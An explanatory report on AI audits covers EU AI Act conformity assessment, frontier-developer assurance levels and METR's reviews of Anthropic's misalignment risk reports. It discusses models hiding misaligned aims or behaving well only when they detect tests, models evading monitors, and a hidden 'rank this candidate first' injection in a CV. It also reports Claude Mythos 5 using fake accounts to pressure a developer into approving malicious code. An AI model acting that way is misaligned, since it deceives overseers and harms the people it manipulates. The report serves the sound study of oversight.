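|---|---|---|
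| Risk management | Organisation | Staff look for possible harm to applicants, reduce it, and keep doing so for as long as the tool is in use |
| Data governance | Both | Staff check the data for bias, and the data must be relevant and sufficiently representative |
| Technical documentation | Organisation | A file describes the design, data and tests in enough detail for an authority to judge the tool |
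| Logging | System | The tool automatically records events while it runs |
| Instructions for users | Both | Recruiters can interpret the scores and know how accurate they are |
| Human oversight | System | Recruiters can understand, override and stop the tool |
| Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | System | The tool performs consistently and withstands errors and attacks |
| Quality management system | Organisation | Written policies and procedures cover all of this work |

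*Article 17* on artificialintelligenceact.eu lists 13 aspects of the provider's work that the quality management system must cover. The first is a strategy for complying with the Act, and the last is an accountability framework that sets out the responsibilities of managers and other staff.

Human oversight depends on both the system's design and how people use it. The provider must design the tool so that recruiters can overrule it, and the employer must assign competent people to oversee it. Even a well-designed override would give applicants little protection if recruiters accepted almost every score without reading the CVs.

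The Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy but doesn't give a number. Providers must test their systems against metrics and thresholds they chose beforehand. They decide how strict the thresholds are, as under ISO/IEC 42001, and how many cases to test. Suppose the hiring tool shortlists 30 per cent of men and 24 per cent of equally qualified women. If the company tests it on 50 applications from each group, the margin of error on the difference is about 17 percentage points, so the test would probably miss the six-point gap. With 5,000 from each, the margin is under two points.

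### Who needs an outside assessor

Most of the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the EU AI Act do not require an outside assessor. The European Commission's *Article 43* describes two routes. Under internal control, the provider does the assessment itself. Under the other route, a notified body, which is an independent assessor designated by a national authority, examines the provider's quality management system and technical documentation.

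| Kind of system | Route |
|---|---|
| Biometrics, such as remote face recognition | The provider may choose either route if it has fully applied harmonised standards, and otherwise needs a notified body |
| The other seven areas in Annex III: critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democracy | Internal control |
| AI in products that already have EU safety rules, such as medical devices and lifts | The procedure in the product's own law, which often involves a notified body |

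Providers of biometric systems cannot yet choose their assessment route, because there are no harmonised standards for the requirements in Articles 8 to 15. They will need a notified body unless such standards appear before the duties apply or the Commission issues its own specifications.

Some product laws let manufacturers assess their own products if they follow harmonised standards. The Digital Omnibus confirms that manufacturers keep this option when they add a high-risk AI component, but they must also apply standards or Commission specifications that cover all the Act's requirements for the AI system. The Omnibus also moved machinery out of this group of product laws, and the Commission must add equivalent AI requirements to the machinery rules by August 2028.

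A notified body can examine a system much more closely than most of the assessors described so far. Under the European Commission's *Annex VII*, it reviews both the provider's procedures and the system's documentation. It can access the training and test data, ask for more tests, and run its own if the provider's tests don't satisfy it. It can also access the model itself, but only if all other checks have failed to establish whether the system conforms. After approval, it carries out periodic audits.

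### One hiring tool, step by step

The billing company built its hiring tool on a supplier's language model and uses the tool under its own name, so the company counts as the tool's provider. Once the duties apply, it would take the following steps.

1. **Classification.** The company writes a statement of what the tool is for. A tool that only converted CVs to a standard format might be exempt as a narrow procedural task, though the company would still have to document its reasoning and register the tool. This tool scores applicants, which is a form of profiling, and a listed system that profiles people is always high-risk.
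2. **Development.** The company keeps a risk register, records of where its data came from, and test results. It also needs a written agreement with the model's supplier that covers the information and technical access it requires.
3. **Technical documentation.** The company compiles a file on the tool's design, data, oversight measures and performance. The file includes test reports, which the people responsible must date and sign. Smaller companies may use a simplified form.
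4. **Internal control.** Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*, a law firm's copy of the rules, sets out three checks. The company verifies that its quality management system meets Article 17, that the documentation shows the tool meets the requirements, and that the way it developed and monitors the tool matches the documentation. The annex doesn't prescribe a report, so a sensible company would keep a signed checklist that links each requirement to a piece of evidence.
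5. **Declaration.** Someone signs an EU declaration of conformity, by which the company takes legal responsibility for the tool. The company keeps it for ten years, applies the CE marking (the EU's general sign of conformity) and registers the tool in an EU database. Applicants can read the declaration and the instructions there, but not the test reports.
6. **Post-market monitoring.** The company follows a written plan for collecting data on how the tool performs in use, and keeps the logs for at least six months. It must report a serious incident to the authorities, normally within 15 days of learning about it. Such incidents include breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, such as those against discrimination.
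7. **Reassessment.** If the company substantially modifies the tool, it has to repeat the conformity assessment. Replacing the language model would probably count.

The bias tests in the second step may require sensitive data, such as applicants' ethnicity or disabilities. The Digital Omnibus lets providers use such data only when no other data would suffice, and they must delete it once they have corrected the bias. This protects applicants, but an inspector a year later may be unable to rerun the test and have to rely on the signed report.

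The sixth step is the only one that produces evidence of outcomes from real use, and this evidence is hard to collect for a hiring tool. The company can see how its hires perform, but it never learns how the rejected applicants would have done. If the tool wrongly rejects people who took a career break, its performance figures may still look excellent. A good monitoring plan would have recruiters read a random sample of rejected applications without seeing the tool's scores. The Commission plans to publish guidance with a template for monitoring plans by 2 September 2027. An earlier version of the law would have made the template compulsory, but the Omnibus made it voluntary to give providers more flexibility.

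### The dates in force

Before the Omnibus, the duties for hiring tools and other Annex III systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The main dates are now as follows:

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Most of the bans |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, including fines for providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 December 2026 | New bans on AI that creates sexual images of children, or of adults without their consent |
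| 2 December 2027 | High-risk systems in Annex III, a delay of 16 months |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk AI in regulated products, a delay of 12 months |

The text in the Official Journal of the European Union attributes the delay to late standards and slow preparations by national authorities. These reasons are understandable, since companies would have had to pay for compliance work without knowing what authorities would accept. But people such as job applicants will have to wait another 16 months for the protection.

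The rules don't apply to a system that is already on the market or in use on the relevant date, unless its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. If the billing company starts using its hiring tool in November 2027, it can avoid the conformity assessment as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. This gives the company a reason to launch the tool early and then not improve it.

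### EN 18286 and the limits of ISO/IEC 42001

Harmonised standards translate the Act's broad requirements into more specific ones. Providers don't have to use them, but a system that meets them is legally presumed to conform to the requirements they cover. According to *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, this presumption applies only once the standards have been published in the Official Journal.

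In May 2023, the Commission asked two European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, for the standards. The European Parliament's research briefing *AI Act* reports that the organisations missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By late October 2026, only one harmonised standard was in place, and the rest were still in development.

EN 18286, called prEN 18286 as a draft, describes how providers in any sector should set up and maintain the quality management system that Article 17 requires, according to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026). CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* dates its approval to June 2026. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, records that it took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October.

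Smith, in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, reports that the Commission's AI Office indicated in May 2024 that an existing standard, ISO/IEC 42001, was not fully aligned with the Act. The draft of EN 18286 defines quality as compliance with the Act, whereas a company using ISO/IEC 42001 can set its own objectives and decide which risks are acceptable. Modulos, a vendor of compliance software, adds that the Act regulates individual AI systems as products, not management systems.

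The billing company's certificate, for example, leaves out the hiring tool, the only one of its systems that the Act treats as high-risk. Even if the company widened the certificate's scope to include the tool, the auditor wouldn't check for everything Article 17 requires, such as a procedure for reporting serious incidents by the Act's deadlines.

Work already done for ISO/IEC 42001 still has some value. ELOT's *prEN 18286*, the draft circulated by the Greek standards body, includes an annex that maps its clauses to those of ISO/IEC 42001, and another on consulting people about their fundamental rights. BSI's *BS EN 18286:2026* (2026) recommends that companies with an ISO/IEC 42001 system use the mapping to find out what they still need.

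EN 18286 mainly helps a provider show that it meets Article 17. It doesn't create a presumption that a hiring tool is accurate or that its data are representative, and providers are still waiting for standards on those subjects. The way CEN and CENELEC write these standards has also drawn criticism. In the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), published on 27 November, Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho called for more openness. Her request matters because the standards, though written by private organisations, will influence how much protection people get.

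### General-purpose models

The language model inside the hiring tool comes under the Act's separate rules for general-purpose models, which don't require a conformity assessment or CE marking. Providers must document the model, give information to companies that build on it, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of the most capable models, which could cause harm on a large scale, must also evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft and attack.

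Providers can use a voluntary code of practice to show they meet these duties. The Commission presents the code as comparable to harmonised standards, but the European Parliament briefing points out that it gives no presumption of conformity. The Commission had not requested any standards for these models by October 2026.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (GPAI) covers organisation as well as testing. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that providers must assign four responsibilities for large-scale risks: overseeing them, owning them, supporting and monitoring the work, and providing assurance. Providers must also give the people responsible enough money, staff, information and computing power. These requirements would make it harder for a company to appoint a head of safety without providing the resources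 for the job.

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models itself, and it can appoint independent experts to help. EdLaw's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* confirms that the Commission's power to fine providers began on the same date. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The AI Office will also supervise many systems whose provider developed the underlying model. It would therefore supervise a hiring tool that a model developer built and sold itself, while a national authority would supervise the billing company's tool.

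### What the Act covers and leaves out

The Act is strongest on documentation and legal accountability. A provider that signs a declaration can't later argue that nobody was responsible for the system, and the authorities can demand the supporting documentation. EdLaw's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)* notes that people can complain to these authorities and, for many high-risk systems, get an explanation of a decision that affects them. Certificates and maturity assessments don't give people these rights.

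The Act covers vulnerabilities broadly but not in detail. Article 15 mentions poisoned training data and inputs designed to make a model fail. A job applicant might try something like this by hiding the instruction "rank this candidate first" in white text on a CV, but the Act doesn't tell the company how to test for it. A list such as OWASP's would be more useful for that.

The Act has no maturity scale, so the CE marking, like the AIUC-1 trustmark, doesn't show by how much a tool exceeded the requirements. The Act also has no trust score. An employer comparing two hiring tools could look up the accuracy stated in their instructions, but the providers might have measured it differently.

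### Arguments about self-assessment

When the EU was debating the Act in 2021, its data protection authorities argued that an outside body should generally assess high-risk systems before release. Critics of self-assessment have good reasons for this view. The provider chooses the tests and thresholds, benefits from a favourable result, and may not know what it has missed. Purolea, the drug manufacturer, could have assessed itself in good faith and still missed the rule it was breaking.

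In the Act's recitals, the legislators defend limiting outside assessment "at least in an initial phase". They acknowledge that it is important, but argue that certifiers' experience is mostly in product safety and that systems such as hiring tools pose different risks. Defenders of the limit can also point to the shortage of assessors. If every Annex III system had needed a notified body, the delay might have been even longer, and inexperienced assessors might have approved systems after only skimming the paperwork.

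Defenders of self-assessment can add that it has legal consequences under the Act, unlike a self-scored maturity model. How well this deters careless providers depends on enforcement. Suppose a company with a turnover of €200 million could save €300,000 by cutting its tests short. The maximum fine for breaching most of the Act's duties would be €15 million, so a 2 per cent chance of that fine would cancel out the saving. If the authority would impose only a tenth of the maximum, the chance would have to be 20 per cent. National authorities that were set up late may struggle to inspect enough companies to make a fine that likely.

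Article 43 lets the Commission extend assessment by notified bodies to the other seven areas in Annex III, after considering how well internal control works and whether there are enough assessors. To find out how well internal control works, authorities could ask notified bodies to reassess a random sample of self-assessed systems. If 20 of 100 failed, the true failure rate would probably be between about 12 and 28 per cent. This would be much better evidence than a count of complaints, because applicants may never learn why they were rejected.

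## Auditing frontier developers: assurance levels and METR's review of Anthropic

The billing company bought access to the language model behind its agent and its hiring tool from a frontier developer, one of the few companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. If that developer let an intruder tamper with the model, or released it despite worrying test results, the billing company's own tests might never reveal it. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose that independent auditors examine these developers from the inside. They argue that an audit of a company that builds on a frontier model is fully credible only if somebody has also audited the model.

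Miles Brundage, the lead author, works at AVERI, the non-profit that AIUC helps fund. Two other contributors work at AIUC and three at METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, so some of the people recommending more audits could end up doing them.

### Why the audit covers the whole company

Brundage and colleagues count a system as frontier if its general performance is no more than a year behind the best available. They concentrate on developers that don't release their models' weights, the numbers that training produces and that are needed to run the model. An auditor would check whether the company's statements about safety and security are true, and judge its systems and practices against its own policies, the law and industry best practice. The audit would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, theft of models or data, and social effects such as addiction to AI.

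Most outside testing today examines one model at a time. Brundage and colleagues warn that this invites "abstraction errors", in which an assessor examines one part and draws a conclusion about the whole. Suppose testers find that a model refuses every request to help with a cyber attack. They learn very little from this about any version without those refusals that the developer's staff use internally, or about how easily a thief could copy the weights and remove the refusals. They also can't tell whether managers would have delayed the release if the test had gone badly. Managers have commercial reasons not to delay, and Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on safety teams to narrow their checks or sign off early to meet a launch date.

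Internal use is the hardest of these for outsiders to see. In July 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had not released its most capable model, which it called "Model 2". Customers could not have tested it, but an unreleased model can still do harm if staff let it write code and run experiments with little supervision.

### What deep access means

Under the proposal, auditors could see a model's internal workings, how the company trained it, how the company divides its computing power between projects, and records of the company's safety decisions. They could also interview staff. Their access would depend on the audit's scope and how much confidence it is meant to give.

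Suppose a developer claims that it tests every new model for dangerous abilities before its staff start using it. An auditor could list the large training runs in the computing records, look up when staff first used each resulting model, and compare those dates with the test logs. If staff started using one model a week before its tests, the auditor could ask the engineers why. Someone with access only to the public product could not check the claim.

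Developers worry that auditors will leak trade secrets or details that would help attackers. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to only a few members of the audit team, on the company's premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement. Another suggestion is to have an AI system summarise documents that are too sensitive to share. The auditor would then have to trust the summary, which is harder if the developer's own model wrote it.

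### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, which show how much an auditor checked and how much they assumed. Higher levels take more time and money.

| Level | Access | Duration | Methods | Taken on trust | Confidence gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Some non-public information, mainly about one system | A limited period | Test the system and review what the company supplies | Much of what the company says | Some confidence in that system's properties |
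| 2 | More non-public information, including about the company | Longer | Check more statements directly and assess risks across the company | Less of what the company says | More confidence, extending to company-level risks |
| 3 | The full range of relevant systems and processes | Longer still | Verify claims directly and look for subtle errors | Few assumptions | High confidence, without fully excluding deception |
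| 4 | Enough to expose a company that is hiding something | Continuous | Verification that works even if the company tries to mislead | As little as possible | Auditors can rule out any deception serious enough to matter |

The scale resembles the accountants' distinction between limited and reasonable assurance, since both reflect how thoroughly the assessor investigated. The AI levels put more emphasis on whether the assessor assumed the company was honest.

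Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a baseline for all frontier developers because it matches the best current practice, so companies could adopt it without waiting for new methods. They want the most advanced developers to reach level 2 soon, because the newest and most capable systems are the least understood and mistakes with them could do the most damage. Level 2 would also examine company-level risks, including those from models that only staff can use. Requiring it of all frontier developers at once would be expensive, and there are few auditors to do the work.

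Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible, either technically or organisationally. The main difficulty at level 4 is completeness, because an auditor could verify every document a company provides and still miss a model that none of them mentions. To rule this out, the auditor would need, for example, a reliable account of all the company's computing hardware and what ran on it. If the account were accurate only to within 5 per cent, a secret project using 2 per cent of the company's computing power could go unnoticed. The auditor would also need to prove, without exposing the model to theft, that the model under test is the same one that staff and customers use. Brundage and colleagues call for research and early trials to develop such methods.

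The case for auditing rests partly on experience with lower levels of access. Brundage and colleagues report that British and American government testers found safety problems that developers fixed before release. These few successes are encouraging, but they don't show how many problems the testers missed.

### What Anthropic claimed

METR's work on Anthropic is an example of outside review in practice. In its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August and covering models up to 15 July, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment was low. (A model is misaligned if it pursues aims its developers did not intend.) Anthropic had rated this risk "very low" in its previous report, and said in the new one that the evidence could still plausibly support that rating.

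The argument consists of eight claims, which fall into four groups.

| Subject | What Anthropic claims | What could undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | The models are unlikely to be very good at doing harm covertly | They may be better at it than Anthropic believes, or improve suddenly as models get larger |
| Alignment | Known misalignment would do little harm on average, severe hidden misalignment is unlikely or would do little harm, and the risk that somebody deliberately engineered it is low | Models may behave well because they recognise tests, or misbehave only in situations that nobody tested |
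| Safeguards | Monitoring and other measures would probably prevent a catastrophe | A model might evade them |
| Threat modelling | Anthropic has considered the possible routes to catastrophe well enough | There may be a route that nobody thought of |

Anthropic considers it "very unlikely" that a model has severe misalignment that is unknown and pervasive, meaning that it affects the model's behaviour generally. But if a model did have it, Anthropic thinks its safeguards are only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. Anthropic's argument therefore depends heavily on such misalignment being absent, or on the model being too weak to do much harm.

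Anthropic gives four reasons for thinking hidden misalignment is absent: experience with earlier models, experiments with training processes designed to produce bad behaviour, the way it trained the current models, and the results of its alignment tests. None is decisive, and Anthropic says two of them make hidden misalignment only "somewhat unlikely". Combining them helps most if they would fail for different reasons. If two independent checks each miss a problem one time in five, both will miss it one time in 25. But if a single blind spot causes both misses, the figure remains one in five. A model hiding its aims during tests could cause this kind of shared failure, because Anthropic also relied on tests to judge its earlier models.

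The report includes Claude's review of the argument. A model may well find a gap in the reasoning, but its opinion is weak evidence about whether models like it are trustworthy.

Anthropic also considers catastrophe from customers' use of its models less likely than catastrophe from its own use. If that is right, an audit of only the public product would miss most of this risk, which supports Brundage and colleagues' case for examining the whole company.

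### What METR saw and concluded

In October, METR researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to veto the review's publication or redact any part of it, but did neither. METR made minor changes after hearing Anthropic's comments but kept all its conclusions.

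The best guess of METR's reviewers was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and much less on the company's safeguards and alignment training. They described Anthropic's report as "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk if it existed. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

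It is consistent to agree with a conclusion and reject much of the argument for it. For example, someone can correctly say that a bridge is safe today because no lorries use it, even if the engineer's calculations are poor, but those calculations will matter as soon as lorries start using the bridge.

METR had reached a similar verdict in May, when it reviewed the section of an earlier Anthropic report on the risk of AI automating research and development (METR, 2026). Anthropic had cited a survey of how its staff used the model Claude Opus 4.6. METR objected to the survey's small sample, framing and coarse answer options, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing response as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the "very low" rating based on the report alone. It agreed because other evidence, including its own tests, had since indicated that the model could not automate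 research and development in key fields.

These reviews are more useful than a pass-or-fail verdict. Summarizing either one as "METR agrees that the risk is low" would be accurate but would leave out the finding that should concern Anthropic most.

### Which level the review resembles

Judging by its published terms, the October review seems to fall slightly below level 1, though this is not METR's own rating. Level 1 represents best practice as of January 2026, and METR had more to work with before then. For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR had internal documents, written answers to questions and interviews with staff. In March 2026, it had an unredacted report on Opus 4.6, a draft of Anthropic's internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions (METR, 2026). The October reviewers had one long document written by Anthropic.

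The October review covered misalignment, internal use and monitoring, which are company-level matters that belong at level 2 or above, but its evidence was much too limited for that scope. METR could judge whether Anthropic's reasoning made sense and whether the cited evidence supported it, but it had few ways to find evidence Anthropic had left out.

METR (2026) used methods closer to level 1 in a different engagement, a pre-release assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1's AI research abilities. Anthropic gave METR scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire, an interview with one of its staff and ten business days of access to the model. METR ran a few of its own tests but relied primarily on information from Anthropic and on what it already knew about earlier models. METR was not paid for this evaluation, which removes one conflict of interest, but Anthropic could review and edit the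 text before METR signed off.

Access has since improved. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had started to get "employee-like access". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six evaluators have workspace and equipment in the company's offices. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) explains that Anthropic can't veto what the evaluators publish. The company can still require them to remove certain sensitive findings.

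METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on extensive non-public data, which brings it closer to level 2. METR could freely state its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR was allowed to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on the missing material, so readers at least know that important evidence is missing.

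An audit can therefore give the auditor much more confidence than it gives the public. The levels describe how deeply the auditor looked, but a reader also needs to know how much of the evidence the company let the auditor publish.

### When a safety claim expires

A claim that rests on limited capability lasts only until somebody builds a more capable model. Invented numbers show how quickly the position could change. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a model is seriously misaligned, a 1 per cent chance that a misaligned model would be able to cause a catastrophe, and a 50 per cent chance that safeguards would fail to stop it. The overall risk is

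0.10 × 0.01 × 0.50 = 0.0005, or one in 2,000.

The next model is no more likely to be misaligned and has the same safeguards, but the chance that it would be able to cause a catastrophe is 50 per cent. The risk is now

0.10 × 0.50 × 0.50 = 0.025, or one in 40.

To bring the risk back to one in 2,000 through alignment alone, the developer would have to reduce the chance of misalignment from 10 per cent to 0.2 per cent and have good enough evidence to show it had done so. METR objected that Anthropic's report fell far short of ruling out misalignment.

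Evidence about capability is also getting harder to collect. In June, METR (2026) tried to find the limits of Mythos 5 with 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model evaluated by METR had solved before, and METR could not use the tasks to set an upper limit on its abilities. METR still thought the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, partly because it misread subtle instructions and made poor choices in an open-ended research task, weaknesses that developers are trying hard to remove.

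It is also not always clear whether a model has already crossed a threshold, even one meant to give people time to prepare. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already reached Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

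Brundage and colleagues want auditors to attach conditions to their conclusions, so that a conclusion lapses automatically when one of its main assumptions stops being true. If a conclusion depends on models being unable to do certain tasks, the developer could name those tasks in advance. The conclusion would then lapse as soon as a new model succeeded at one of them, without waiting for the next review. The developer would also need to start gathering evidence for its safeguards and its models' alignment before that happened, since this evidence can take longer to produce than a new model.

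### Models that recognise tests

Behavioural tests rely on a model acting the same way when nobody is testing it. Models can sometimes tell when they are being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. If a misaligned model behaves well whenever it suspects a test, its good results are much weaker evidence of how it behaves the rest of the time.

Suppose again that there is a 10 per cent chance that a model is misaligned. If tests catch 95 per cent of misaligned models and an aligned model always passes, a clean result lowers that chance to about 0.6 per cent. Now suppose a misaligned model recognises the tests 80 per cent of the time and always passes when it does. It would pass 81 per cent of the time overall, so a clean result would lower the chance only to about 8.3 per cent. More tests of the same kind would barely help, because a model that recognised the first would probably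 recognise the rest.

Anthropic acknowledges, as one limitation of its argument, that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes. This was also METR's (2026) main disagreement with Anthropic's assessment of Opus 4.6 in March.

During an evaluation by the UK's AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to pressure a real software developer into approving malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Newer models behaved better, but Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether the cause was better training or the models detecting that they were being evaluated. The test results alone can't settle this, because either cause would produce the same improvement. Only better training would also improve behavior in real use.

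Auditors can respond by building tests from records of real work, which give a model fewer clues that it is being tested. With access to the model's internal workings, they can look for signals associated with being tested, try to suppress them and see whether the behaviour changes. They can also examine what the model did in ordinary use, although those records may contain few situations in which a misaligned model would have had much to gain. None of these methods is conclusive, but together they would make a clean result much more informative than one from a standard test. Most of them need deeper access than the October reviewers had.

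A developer can also rely more on safeguards that work whatever the model tries to do. For example, the billing agent's database permission blocks access to other customers' records whether or not the agent acts as if it is in a test. Frontier developers have similar tools, such as isolated environments and human review of code. These are harder to rely on when the model is skilled enough at programming that it might get around them, so auditors should try to break the safeguards rather than just confirm that they exist.

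### Can auditors keep pace?

Sceptics can argue that frontier AI changes too fast for audits to be much use. Jurkovic and colleagues published their review 97 days after the coverage date of the report they examined, and Anthropic introduced Mythos 5.1 in between. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) was a trial assessment of the AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It covered one month and appeared nine weeks after that month ended. Brundage and colleagues concede that some audit conclusions may become misleading within days or weeks.

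They propose matching the timing of each check to what it examines. An auditor could review governance and safety culture periodically, because they change slowly. A new model or a serious incident would trigger a further review, and software would continuously monitor things that change daily, such as how a model responds to requests. Such monitoring is sensible for changes that software can measure. It is less helpful for detecting whether a model has hidden aims, because a model that conceals them may respond just as a well-behaved one would.

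Embedded evaluators should be faster than visiting ones because they can follow a model during training instead of waiting for a finished report. But six people can't follow everything at a large developer, and Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff for the job. Gyges also argues that METR isn't independent enough, because some of its staff have close social ties to employees of AI companies, and that Anthropic could revoke any authority it gives METR.

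The October review is partial evidence against the charge about independence, because METR severely criticised Anthropic's argument when the company could have blocked publication. However, outsiders can't know whether such a veto has ever discouraged a harsher review, so removing it was an improvement. The point about authority is harder to answer, because METR can publish a warning but can't make Anthropic delay a model, and a company that disliked the warnings could end the arrangement.

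Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, objects more fundamentally that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature, because there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control. Companies report good results on alignment benchmarks, but their training may only have taught the models to do well on those benchmarks. An accountant can check a company's profits against agreed rules, but no such rules exist for estimating the probability that a model is misaligned. Cotra therefore wants companies to publish more of their evidence, so that researchers can argue about it and eventually develop standards.

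Brundage and colleagues reply that publication can't replace auditing, because some details would help criminals or rivals. Both sides have a point. In the November assessment, METR saw much more than the public did, yet both its researchers and Anthropic's remained very unsure how to interpret the evidence, much of which had several plausible readings. Other scientists might have helped, but they couldn't see most of it. Developers could publish the evidence that wouldn't help criminals or rivals, such as survey questions and test methods, and give auditors confidential access to the rest.

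Auditors can check many things without a settled science of misalignment, such as whether a company ran the tests it said it ran, whether its monitoring was switched on, and whether managers overruled the safety team. These are factual questions, much like whether the billing company kept its database permission active all year. METR, for example, caught the miscounted survey response without solving any scientific problem.

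Developers can also reduce the gap by slowing down. Cotra notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have reported slowing some of their training to improve safety after a series of incidents. If an auditor can't finish in time, the new model has no current assurance. The developer then has to decide whether to wait, and customers such as the billing company can decide whether to keep using the older model until the audit is complete.

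## Who may audit: the Illinois law, the White House accord and the UK roadmap

Anthropic chose to let METR review it, but from January 2028 an Illinois law will require the largest frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year. An accord that six companies signed at the White House in September 2026 also calls for outside auditors, but nobody can enforce it. Both the law and the accord largely let developers decide who is qualified to audit them. The British government tried to answer that question in a 2025 plan for its assurance industry.

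### Which developers the Illinois law covers

Governor JB Pritzker signed the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) in the first week of July 2026. The act made Illinois the third state with a safety law for large AI developers and the first to require an outside audit (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

The audit duty applies to "large frontier developers". These are companies that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations, including any later fine-tuning, and that together with their affiliates had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. The billing company bought a finished model, so the Act doesn't cover it. The company that trained the model probably qualifies.

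The Act covers catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert help with a weapon such as a biological one, evading human control, or carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. Smaller harms don't count, however many there are. For example, a model that stole $2,000 from each of a million people in separate incidents would cause $2 billion of damage without meeting the definition.

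### What the auditor checks

Each large developer must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", a set of procedures for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must cover ten topics, including how the developer decides that a model is dangerous, uses outside testers, protects unreleased weights and manages the risks of using models internally. The developer must also publish a report with each new model. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, it must send the state's emergency management agency summaries of its assessments of the risks from internal use.

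The auditor checks whether the developer has "substantially complied" with these duties, and doesn't have to judge whether a model is safe. Suppose a developer promises in its framework that outside experts will spend ten working days testing whether each new model can help with biological weapons, but the auditor finds that they had only three days with the latest one. If this is a material deviation, the auditor must describe it in the audit report and explain why it happened. The auditor must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff responsible for them have enough power to do the job.

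If the framework had promised only "appropriate outside testing", three days might have been enough. As under ISO/IEC 42001, the company writes the rules that the auditor applies. A vague framework is also legally safer, because a developer that breaks its own framework violates the Act. The developer must publish any material change to its framework within 30 days, with a justification. Outsiders can therefore see when it weakens a promise, but the auditor would have no grounds for marking it down.

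The required audit covers only the section of the Act on frameworks and reports. The duty to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours is in another section, and it is narrow. The theft of a model's weights counts as an incident only if it leads to death or injury. A break-in like the one at Hugging Face, if it injured nobody and did less than $1 billion of damage, would count only if the model had deceived its developer in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. A developer could therefore get a clean audit report for a year in which its agents hacked another company.

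### Independence, competence and access

Under the Act, neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay for the audit, but the payment can't depend on the result.

The Illinois General Assembly didn't define "financial interest". Shares would clearly count, but a consulting contract might not. If it doesn't, an auditor could help a developer write its framework and then check whether the developer followed it. The draft rules for ISO/IEC 42001 certifiers prohibit that sort of arrangement, but the Illinois auditor only has to disclose any conflicts of interest and explain how it manages them.

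The rule on payment prevents a harsh report from reducing an auditor's fee that year, but the auditor still has a financial reason to be lenient. The Act sets no minimum term for an auditor's contract, so the developer could hire someone else the next year. An auditor that charges $2 million a year and hopes to keep the client for five years would then lose the other $8 million.

An auditor must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" and have experience of employing or contracting experts in frontier model safety. Accountants who know the standards may therefore have to work with safety researchers who know the models, as the AICPA and AIUC are doing for AI agents. However, there are no accepted standards yet for judging whether a developer has managed catastrophic risk well. The Act also makes no public body responsible for approving auditors, so the developer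 has to judge their competence itself.

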